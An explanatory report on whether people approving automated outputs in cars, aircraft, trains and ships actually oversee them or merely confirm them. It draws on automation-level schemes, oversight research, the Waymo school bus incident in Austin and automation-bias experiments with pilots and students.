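# Human oversight and mere confirmation of automated outputs in safety-critical transport

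## Automated systems in transport and the people who work beside them

An air traffic controller is watching two aircraft whose paths will cross in a few minutes. The radar display shows a suggested heading of 240 degrees beside one of them, with a button marked "accept". The controller clicks the button, and a data link carries the instruction to the cockpit.

Automated systems in many cars, aircraft, trains and ships now sense their surroundings, calculate what should happen next and often make it happen, while a person approves, acknowledges or only watches. That person may be on board or at a screen hundreds of miles away. Manufacturers, operators and lawmakers commonly count on the person to catch the system's errors, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A click on "accept" is poor evidence that the person is checking for errors.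 An air traffic controller who accepts a suggested heading may have compared it with the surrounding traffic, or may have clicked because the last fifty suggestions were fine.

### Output, confirmation, oversight and override

An *output* is anything an automated system produces: a warning, a classification, a recommendation, a planned manoeuvre or an action already under way. A suggested heading is an output, and so is the braking of a car that has detected a pedestrian.

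*Confirmation* means accepting or acknowledging an automated output without evaluating it, as when a controller clicks to accept a suggested heading only because the button has appeared. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which also covers a controller who checks the traffic before clicking.

*Human oversight* means monitoring a system, evaluating its outputs and intervening when needed, so that harm becomes less likely or less severe. A controller oversees the tool by comparing the heading it suggests with the other traffic, noticing a third aircraft in the way and choosing a different turn. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar working definition. It treats oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. Oversight is effective if it reduces harm, which the mere presence of a person does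 not guarantee. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight from slower work, such as that of engineers who track a system's performance over many runs and retrain it. Drivers, pilots and controllers oversee single outputs in real time.

A person *overrides* an automated system by rejecting, changing or reversing its output, or by stopping the system. Inside Unmanned Systems describes an automatic taxiing system for aircraft that detects obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor. The flight crew monitor it and can override or disconnect it at any time. A pilot who disconnects it to stop short of a fuel truck has overridden it.

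### The human roles

In a partly automated car, most of the system's outputs are the car's own movements. The car holds its lane, brakes for the vehicle ahead or turns at a junction, and a display or chime indicates which functions are active. The driver does not have to click anything, but must watch the road and correct the car when it errs. With a point-to-point driver-assistance system, this supervision can last a whole journey. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is launching one such system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in selected Californian cities in December 2026.

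A driverless car has no operator on board. When its software cannot resolve a scene, such as a lane half closed by roadworks, the car can send camera images and a query to a remote assistant. The query might be whether the lane is shut or whether the car may take a particular path around the cones. The assistant answers or picks a path, and the car does its own steering and braking. In remote driving, by contrast, the remote person works the controls.

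In an airliner, the autopilot flies the heading, altitude, speed or route that the crew have entered. Its outputs are control movements, displays of the active mode, and warnings. The pilots choose the targets, check that the aircraft does what they intended, and disconnect the autopilot if it does not. Newer tools also advise the crew. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype called COMBI for flights that can reach neither their destination nor their back-up airport, for example because of a thunderstorm. Finding another airport can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes, since they must weigh fuel, runway, ground handling and the passengers' onward travel. COMBI lists up to three airports in under a minute. The pilots select one, and can query the list on particular parameters.

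Some of the advisories that air traffic controllers receive take effect without confirmation. The same paper describes a sequencing assistant for airports with a single runway. It numbers arriving and departing aircraft in the order they should use the runway and shows the numbers on each flight's electronic strip. If an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected, so that a departure no longer fits in front of it, the assistant swaps the two and can display the reason on demand. The controller can reject the change, but if they do nothing for a short time, it takes effect.

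Train drivers deal with a much older and simpler output. On British railways, the Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal at caution or danger. If the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds, the system applies the brakes. Once the driver has pressed it, the driver is responsible for slowing the train, though any other protection system on the line may still intervene.

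On a ship's bridge, radar equipment calculates how close another vessel will pass and raises an alarm if the distance is too small, while a track-control system may be steering the planned route. The officer of the watch acknowledges the alarm, checks the other vessel by eye and by radar, and decides whether to alter course. Autonomous ships move part of this work ashore. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on oversight in safety-critical industries, including work on maritime "autonomy operators". These operators depend on the control centre's equipment for everything they know about the ship. They monitor data on its condition and the traffic around it, and arrange a backup intervention when it needs one.

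These roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The suggested heading stays unsent, the new runway order goes ahead, the train brakes and the partly automated car drives on. An old scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, reproduced in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describes part of this difference. It has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, as with the heading. At the sixth, the human has only a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts, as with the runway order.

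### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in these phrases is an engineering control loop, in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. Driving involves several nested loops. Steering and speed control run from moment to moment, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and choosing a route can take minutes to hours. Automation may take over steering and speed control, the innermost loop, and leave the others to the driver.

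One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" comes from a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace. Later writers used the phrase loosely, some for drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel and others for drivers who had stopped paying attention to the road. To clarify the term, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019) defined it in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* by whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation. The group came from universities, carmakers and public bodies in Europe, North America and Japan.

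- *In the loop*: the driver controls the vehicle and monitors the situation.
- *On the loop*: the driver does not control the vehicle but does monitor the situation.
- *Out of the loop*: the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not the driver controls the vehicle.

For Merat and colleagues, a driver who holds the wheel while daydreaming is out of the loop. In their account, monitoring requires the driver to watch the situation and understand how it will develop. The situation can include the automated system's actions and state. They treat the driver's positions relative to the loop as regions on a continuum, since a driver who feels the system's steering forces through the wheel is partly in the steering loop.

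Writers on AI policy often use the same terms differently. They call a human "in the loop" when the system waits for a person's approval before acting, and "on the loop" when it acts unless a person steps in. By that usage, the controller who clicks "accept" is in the loop even with no idea where the other aircraft are. Anyone reading a design document that promises a human in the loop needs to find out which meaning is intended.

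### The SAE levels for cars

The common vocabulary for automated driving comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International, which defines six levels from 0 to 5. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that Levels 0 to 2 count as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. The dispute over human roles mostly concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

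At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time. The driver watches for hazards, decides whether the car's behaviour is right and intervenes when it is not. Safety therefore still depends on the driver, even when the car does all the steering, accelerating and braking.

According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a system at Level 3 or above performs the complete driving task, including detecting and responding to objects and events. At Levels 3 and 4 it can do this only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic it was designed for. Inside that domain a Level 3 system both decides and acts, but if it malfunctions or is about to leave the domain, it must request that a person take over. This person, whom the standard calls the "fallback-ready user", need not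 watch the road but must be able to respond to the request.

A Level 4 system decides, acts and handles its own failures. When it cannot safely continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without help. The line between Levels 3 and 4 had caused enough confusion that clarifying it was one of the main changes in the 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The revision also added definitions for remote support, which covers the remote assistant's work.

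Merat and colleagues say that a Level 2 driver has to stay on the loop, while a Level 3 design deliberately lets the driver leave it. They doubt that this always works in practice, because the driver may have to keep monitoring to respond to a takeover request at all. They call for more research on whether a person can safely go from out of the loop to in the loop without a stage in between. They also point out that one vehicle may offer several modes and change between them during a trip. A driver can therefore have to give the car full attention on one stretch of road and very little on the next.

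### EASA's AI levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the relationship between the system and its human user. The names in the table come from EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples for Levels 1 to 3 come from EASA's more detailed guidance of March 2024.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Example |
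|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | People; the AI has no link to decision-making | People | Background collection and analysis of data |
| 1: AI augmentation and assistance | The user, with the AI's support | The user | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot validates or amends |
| 2: Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | The user, or the AI under the user's oversight | The AI, while the user can intervene | An automatic landing, which the pilot can break off |
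| 3: Advanced automation | The AI | The AI, with limited or no real-time human intervention | A drone fleet whose supervisor ends one flight after an alert |

The 2024 guidance splits each of Levels 1 to 3 in two. A Level 1A system gathers or analyses information for the user, while a Level 1B system supports the user's choice between courses of action. Levels 2A and 2B differ in the user's authority, which the guidance defines as the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The user has full authority at Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, and at 2A can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B the user has partial authority. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot and renegotiates them in flight. At Level 3A the user can override the system only upon an alert, when safety or security requires it, and at 3B no user takes part.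 EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the guidance for comment in June, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be "remotely present" or absent.

A small difference in what the controller's click does can change the tool's level. If the controller accepts the heading and then reads it to the pilot over the radio, the tool supports a decision and belongs at Level 1B. If the click itself sends the instruction, the tool looks more like Level 2A, which includes systems that carry out a course of action after the user has chosen it. The guidance is not entirely clear on this point, because it also allows some automatic action at Level 1. EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level.

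Neither scheme shows whether the person can do what the level assigns. A Level 2 driver may be looking at a phone, and a controller with full authority over a runway sequence may not have time to use that authority. EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

Whether a role amounts to oversight depends on three conditions:

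- *Evaluation*: the person has the information and skill to judge whether an output is right.
- *Understanding of limits*: the person knows in which conditions the system is likely to fail, and how.
- *Ability to act*: the person has the time, the controls and the authority to reject or change the output, or to stop the system.

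## How to tell oversight from confirmation

A job description seldom shows whether a role meets these conditions. It is more revealing to ask what would have led the person to notice if the output had been wrong, and what would have changed as a result. If the answer to either question is "nothing", the person is confirming the output rather than overseeing it.

Suppose the suggested heading of 240 degrees would turn the aircraft towards a third one. The controller can see the third aircraft on the radar display and choose another heading before anything reaches the cockpit. Now suppose the tool has used an old wind forecast, so the aircraft will pass closer together than the tool calculated. The controller's screen shows neither the forecast nor its age, so nothing would lead the controller to notice the error when clicking. The same controller, using the same button, therefore oversees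 the tool for traffic errors but merely confirms its outputs for wind errors.

It therefore helps to ask how someone would catch a particular error. A usable answer includes a cue (the third aircraft's label), an action (choosing another heading) and a resulting change in what the aircraft does before harm occurs. "An experienced controller would spot it" is too vague. A review of the logs next month might find the error and help improve the tool, but it would be too late to protect these two aircraft.

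Most outputs are right, so an overseer who does the job well will usually change nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that this still counts as oversight, because the person would have stopped a defective output.

A person can also be required to approve every output without overseeing any of them. Baum and Laux call a required approval a "gate" and a power to veto a "switch". On Sheridan's scale, the change from gate to switch falls between the fifth and sixth levels. Even at a gate, someone who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgement "does not thereby become an overseer", as Baum and Laux put it.

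They give the example of a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, but reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. The driver is neither in emergency braking, because the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct it, though someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Anyone assessing the driver's role has to ask the counterfactual question about each function separately.

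Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for a person outside the decision process. On their account, a controller who must approve each heading is part of that process. The same controller may also oversee it, but the two roles can conflict. Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, use the term more broadly. In their air traffic example, each decision to accept or override a suggestion counts as oversight. The controllers compare the tool's predictions with flight strips and reports from ground staff, and they have the authority to ignore the tool or switch it off. The broader usage is more practical for transport, where the person who approves an output is often the only one who can check it.

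### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has four things:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
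- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

A person does not gain causal power from what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace routinely ignores. An option still counts if it is expensive to use, so a button that halts a whole production line gives its operator causal power, even if the operator is reluctant to press it.

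Epistemic access requires an overseer to know about both the danger and the remedy, though it does not require complete knowledge. A ship's officer who sees that the track-control system is steering towards a shoal, but does not know how to disengage it, lacks sufficient epistemic access.

Self-control is the hardest of the four to judge from a design document. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Oversight then fails even if the screens are excellent and the stop button works. Someone who hits the stop button by reflex still counts as self-controlled, because they have acted on a decision.

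A person can have unfitting intentions without malice. In the paper's example, someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass for fear of having no good explanation for overriding it.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much is needed in a given situation. The counterfactual question has the same limit. It can identify a role in which nobody would catch a certain error, but good answers for a few errors do not prove that the role is safe enough.

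Gaube and colleagues build on this work. Under their working definition, the person intervenes when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. They describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm:

- *Handover*: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- *Error detection*: the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it.
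- *Synergy*: the person corrects wrong outputs and relies on right ones, up to the point where person and system together do better than either alone.

A Level 3 car relies on handover, which a takeover request prompts. If the car misreads the road without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and a person prepared only for handover has no reason to look up. A Level 2 driver has to detect errors without a prompt. Synergy also requires the person to leave correct outputs alone. A controller who rejects every suggested heading catches all the bad ones but makes the tool useless.

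The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Oversight is meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality, and effective if it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. The paper argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is acting alone and arrange effective oversight for it.

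On this view, when an airport's controllers accept almost every suggested heading, their clicks alone are not enough to show oversight. But a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove that they are merely confirming, since attentive controllers would also accept almost every suggestion from a very good tool.

Most of the EDPS's examples concern decisions about individuals, such as exam grades and welfare payments, but some also apply to transport. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers were formally allowed to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. The EDPS therefore restates self-control as "agency", which depends on the employer as well as the person's state of mind. An airline has a similar problem if it lets pilots reject a fuel-saving route but questions them whenever they do.

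The requirements map onto the three conditions as follows.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Epistemic access, and self-control to stay attentive | The person has the relevant information, detects it and interprets it correctly | Access to the information needed to evaluate a decision |
| Understanding of limits | Epistemic access to the system's state and risks | A written description of known limitations and failure modes | Awareness of limitations, backed by safeguards in the system |
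| Ability to act | Causal power, and self-control to follow through | Authority, skill and an intervention that is feasible at the time | Means to override, and agency to use them |

The table has no row for fitting intentions because it covers only the three conditions that a designer or employer can supply directly. Nobody can supply an overseer's wish to reduce risk in this way, but targets, workload and reporting rules can weaken it.

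### What a final "approve" button contributes

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can calculate, to classify how much a person contributes to an automated process. It models the process as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the "oracle", here a person) and continue with the answer. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. An emergency stop does not make a query real, because it produces no output.

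This gives three set-ups, which the paper illustrates with a route planner for a car:

- *Trivial monitoring*: the program makes no real queries. The planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- *Endpoint action*: the program makes exactly one real query, and the answer is the final output. The planner offers, say, the fastest and the most fuel-efficient route, and the driver picks one.
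- *Involved interaction*: the program makes several real queries, and nobody has to fix their number in advance. The driver enters "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks about timing, luggage and companions. It may end up recommending the train.

Let *x* be the situation and *f*(*x*) the output the program calculates from it. In trivial monitoring, the result is either *f*(*x*) or nothing, whoever is monitoring. In an endpoint action, the program turns the situation into a question *q*(*x*), and the result is the person's answer, *h*(*q*(*x*)). Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction. In an involved interaction, each answer can change the next question, which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

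A final "approve" button is trivial monitoring. If a tool proposes a heading of 240 degrees, the result is either that heading or none, whether a veteran or a trainee is at the screen. The veteran may know that pilots avoid that heading in the afternoon because of storms over the hills, but cannot add this knowledge to the output. Chiodo and colleagues expect people in such passive roles to be especially prone to fatigue, to automation bias (following an output instead of seeking other information) and to lacking the courage to halt the process. They argue this from the structure of the role and from past cases, and did not measure it.

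The word "trivial" understates the power to stop something. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a human gatekeeper may play a crucial safety role, and a controller who checks every heading and withholds the bad ones passes the counterfactual test with only a stop button. But withholding an output is rarely harmless in moving traffic. Two aircraft on crossing paths keep flying after a halt, which the formal model treats as the end of the process, so the controller also needs a way to send a different heading.

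The power to stop a system is also of little use to a person who has not noticed a problem. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues class the safety driver's role as trivial monitoring, which slightly understates it, because the driver could steer as well as brake. The car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collion but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. Until that warning, the driver could have noticed the danger only by watching the road, but had been looking down since about six seconds before impact.

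A richer set-up does not guarantee better judgement. Pilots who choose one of COMBI's three suggested airports perform an endpoint action even if they always take the top one. Chiodo and colleagues add that a designer could ask people pointless questions, or collect their considered answers and ignore them. The classification therefore gives only an upper limit on a person's contribution, and assessing the actual contribution still requires asking what would happen to a wrong output.

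Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, write that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision provides "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a human role in the loop can work, but only if it is deliberately designed and supported by a substantive argument that it does what its designers intend. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever relies on the person's approval.

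### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a person in Michigan influenced what a driverless car did in Texas without overseeing the car. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (hinged stop signs on its side) out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car was coming from the opposite direction.

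The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not regulate, has published a preliminary account. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
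3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed. The agent's answer was wrong, and the car's first response, to stop, had been right.

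The agent answered a question that the car's software had chosen. This was not confirmation in the strict sense, because the NTSB's account does not mention the agent seeing or approving a finished plan to pass the bus. As far as the published facts go, it was not oversight either. The output that mattered was the car's move past the bus, and nothing in those facts shows what would have led the agent to notice that this move was wrong. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents respond to specific requests and do not continuously monitor vehicles. The NTSB's account does not describe the agent watching the car after the reply, or having any control that could have held it in place.

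In the formal classification, this case falls between an endpoint action and an involved interaction, because the person supplies one answer and the program then does the rest. Chiodo and colleagues mention this arrangement as "one round of ping-pong" but do not analyse it. The prompt in Austin was a real query only if "Yes" would have kept the car waiting. That seems likely, since the car stood still until the reply came, but the order of events does not prove it.

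Because the person supplied the information, the car's software was the remaining check on the person. Waymo also describes the arrangement this way, saying that agents give advice, which the system can use or reject. Waymo (2024) had earlier compared the service to phoning a friend, and stated that the car does not rely solely on the agent's input and keeps using other information after the answer arrives. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes a company statement that the questions are often multiple choice.

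Senator Edward Markey's office questioned seven developers of autonomous vehicles, and all of them assured it that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, concludes that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. The incident is evidence against any guarantee, but a single case cannot show how often cars reject bad advice. The design also poses a problem, because software that sends a question when it cannot confidently classify a scene has little basis for rejecting the answer.

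If Waymo's description is right, its agents are advisers, and nobody should count them as human oversight of the car. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman disputes this description and argues that supplying even one additional input can make someone a driver. On this reading, the car arguably drops to SAE Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it seeks help. That might change who bears the legal duties of a driver, but it would not give the agent a Level 2 driver's view of the road.

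The NTSB has not established why the agent answered "No". It does not say what the agent could see, whether the images were live, or whether they showed the flashing lights and stop arms. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, reports that Waymo's agents generally view camera feeds and sensor data, but that does not show what was on this agent's screen. It is also unclear how the software weighed the answer against its own sensor data. Markey's office writes that the car relied on the agent's incorrect information, but the sequence of events given by the NTSB does not establish that.

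The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the images were poor, the agent needs better ones. If the agent could see the stop arms clearly, the problem may be the wording of the question, the training or the time allowed. If the car's sensors detected the signals but the software discarded that evidence, the software needs to change, however good the agent's view was.

The NTSB published its account on 3 March 2026, and it was still preliminary in September. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. Meanwhile, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has begun reviewing whether a Waymo software update adequately fixed a defect that could make the cars pass school buses after first slowing or stopping (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).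 Most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update, so the agent's wrong answer may be only part of the explanation for Austin. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

### What confirmation is good for

A designer may want a person to click or answer for reasons other than catching errors. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues on the purposes people serve in automated systems. A person may be included to correct errors, slow a process down, justify a decision or be accountable for it. These are legitimate purposes, and a bare confirmation can serve some of them.

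Even mere confirmation leaves a record of who accepted which heading, and when, which helps investigators after an incident. Gaube and colleagues describe developers who analyse accepted and rejected suggestions to find faults in an air traffic tool. Those developers are overseeing the tool, on a slower timescale and with the controllers' clicks as data. The click does not make the flight in question safer. The data are also ambiguous, since a controller who compared the heading with the traffic leaves the same entry as one who did not.

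A required confirmation also creates a pause, during which someone might notice a problem. On a British train, pressing the warning button also shows that the driver is conscious and at the controls, but a driver can press it out of habit and carry on at the same speed. A pause helps catch errors only if the person has something to compare the output with and a way to act on any difference. On the road or in the air, the situation may get worse during the pause.

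The case for a named person is stronger, because people who expect to answer for a decision may take more care over it. Sterz and colleagues count accountability among the things that can improve attention. They also hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Putting a name on a form provides none of these, and it doesn't reliably make people feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The study concerns how participants felt, not how well they would have performed.

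The law may still blame the named person. After the Tempe crash, the safety driver was held criminally liable and Uber was not. Chiodo and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

People can also supply local facts that a system lacks. A ground handler can confirm that a cargo door is shut, and a remote agent can report that police have closed a lane. Such facts can make the system's next output safer, and in some operations nobody else can provide them. But the handler does not see what the system does with the answer and cannot stop it. If the handler checks the wrong door, the system will treat the open one as shut unless a sensor or another person shows otherwise.

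## Why confirming an output adds little protection

Multiplying error rates can make human approval look more protective than it is. Suppose a tool suggests one wrong heading in every 1,000, and a controller working alone would miss one in ten of those errors. By this calculation, if the controller checks every heading, only one in 10,000 would be wrong and still reach a cockpit.

Multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the controller's errors are independent of the tool's. But the controller sees the suggested heading before judging it, and often judges it using the same data as the tool. People in this position miss far more errors than they would without the tool.

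### How an output affects the person checking it

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A ship's officer who overlooks a fishing boat because the radar raised no alarm has made an error of omission. If the radar shows a vessel that isn't there and the officer turns to avoid it despite seeing empty water ahead, that is an error of commission. A confirmation step does not prevent errors of omission, because without an alarm, the officer has nothing to confirm.

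*Complacency* means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. An officer who is also answering the radio and correcting a chart is therefore more prone to complacency than one who only has to watch the radar.

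*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes *anchoring*, in which people agree with an automated decision more often if they see it before forming their own. A controller who has already read "240 degrees" is likely to ask whether 240 is acceptable. Without the suggestion, the controller would have to work out a turn from the traffic, and might notice something relevant while doing so.

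Vigilance is also hard to maintain when faults are rare. If one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong, a controller who receives 100 per shift will see a wrong one about every ten shifts. In between, every extra check confirms that the tool was right and seems like wasted effort.

A run of good suggestions is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the statistical rule of thumb that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A tool that has given 50 good headings in a row could therefore still be wrong 6% of the time. The controller would need about 3,000 headings without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

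Finally, repetition can turn a response into a habit. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and keep asking for permission. Users with this fatigue stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper about software, not a transport experiment, but the rail industry has known of a similar problem for decades.

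### Airline pilots and a poor route

One of the founding experiments on this subject tested how a computer's suggestion changes a pilot's planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours in commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version:

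- *Sketching*: the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer calculated its fuel use and arrival time.
- *Suggestions on request*: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- *Automatic suggestions*: the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. Four of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions chose this route, as did three of the ten who could request suggestions, but only one of the ten who sketched their own routes.

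The groups were small, and a gap as wide as four against one would arise by chance about three times in ten. The first flight gives firmer evidence. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer suggestions took the suggested route around a storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own routes. Six of the sketchers chose a route farther from the storm. To draw the route, they had to zoom in on the point where it turned, where they could see how close the shorter path came to the forecast storm. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and thought it was fine. All the routes chosen on this flight were acceptable, so the result shows a change in how pilots planned rather than a dangerous mistake.

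Layton and colleagues argue that the pilots on the third flight did not accept the poor route blindly. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several created the western alternative, saw that it had moderate turbulence near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then chose the computer's route without checking how uncertain the weather along it was. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better.

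These pilots did more than confirm the suggestion, since they gathered data and compared options. The suggestion still influenced the outcome, because it was the option that remained when they saw flaws in the others. A person who clicks "accept" without comparing anything is even less likely to find the error.

Pilots working without suggestions sometimes chose worse routes. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south around a storm and into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions took the better northern route. A designer who removes the suggestions may therefore lose this benefit.

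### Students with an unreliable aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of automation error in a study published in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

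Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events over about an hour, the aid gave correct prompts for 88, stayed silent for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
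|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events with correct prompts | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid missed almost none of the six events, so the events were easy to see. Students with the aid had the same gauges and map but missed about two in five events. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

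Yet the aid improved the overall score by five events, because each student gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. That is a net benefit if all events matter equally, but in transport they seldom do, and missing one collision course can outweigh many prompt responses to routine events.

The students often followed the aid's instructions even though they estimated, on average, that it was right only about 81% of the time. The true figure, by Skitka's measure, was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits the explanations that Skitka and colleagues proposed in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They suggested that people tend to choose the path of least mental effort, work less hard when they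 share a task, and defer to an apparent authority.

The figures should not be applied directly to a cockpit or control room, because the participants were students with nothing at stake and the aid failed about every six minutes. An aid that failed once a month would give people much less reason to check it. A professional, however, has more to lose from an error and knows the work better.

### Experience, training and a second person

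Experience offers limited protection. Aviation Today also describes trials in which airline pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During preparation, researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available besides the computer's warning message. The computer then gave a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

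Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar conclusion in their review of a wider set of experiments. According to Tan's summary, complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, and training alone does not prevent the errors.

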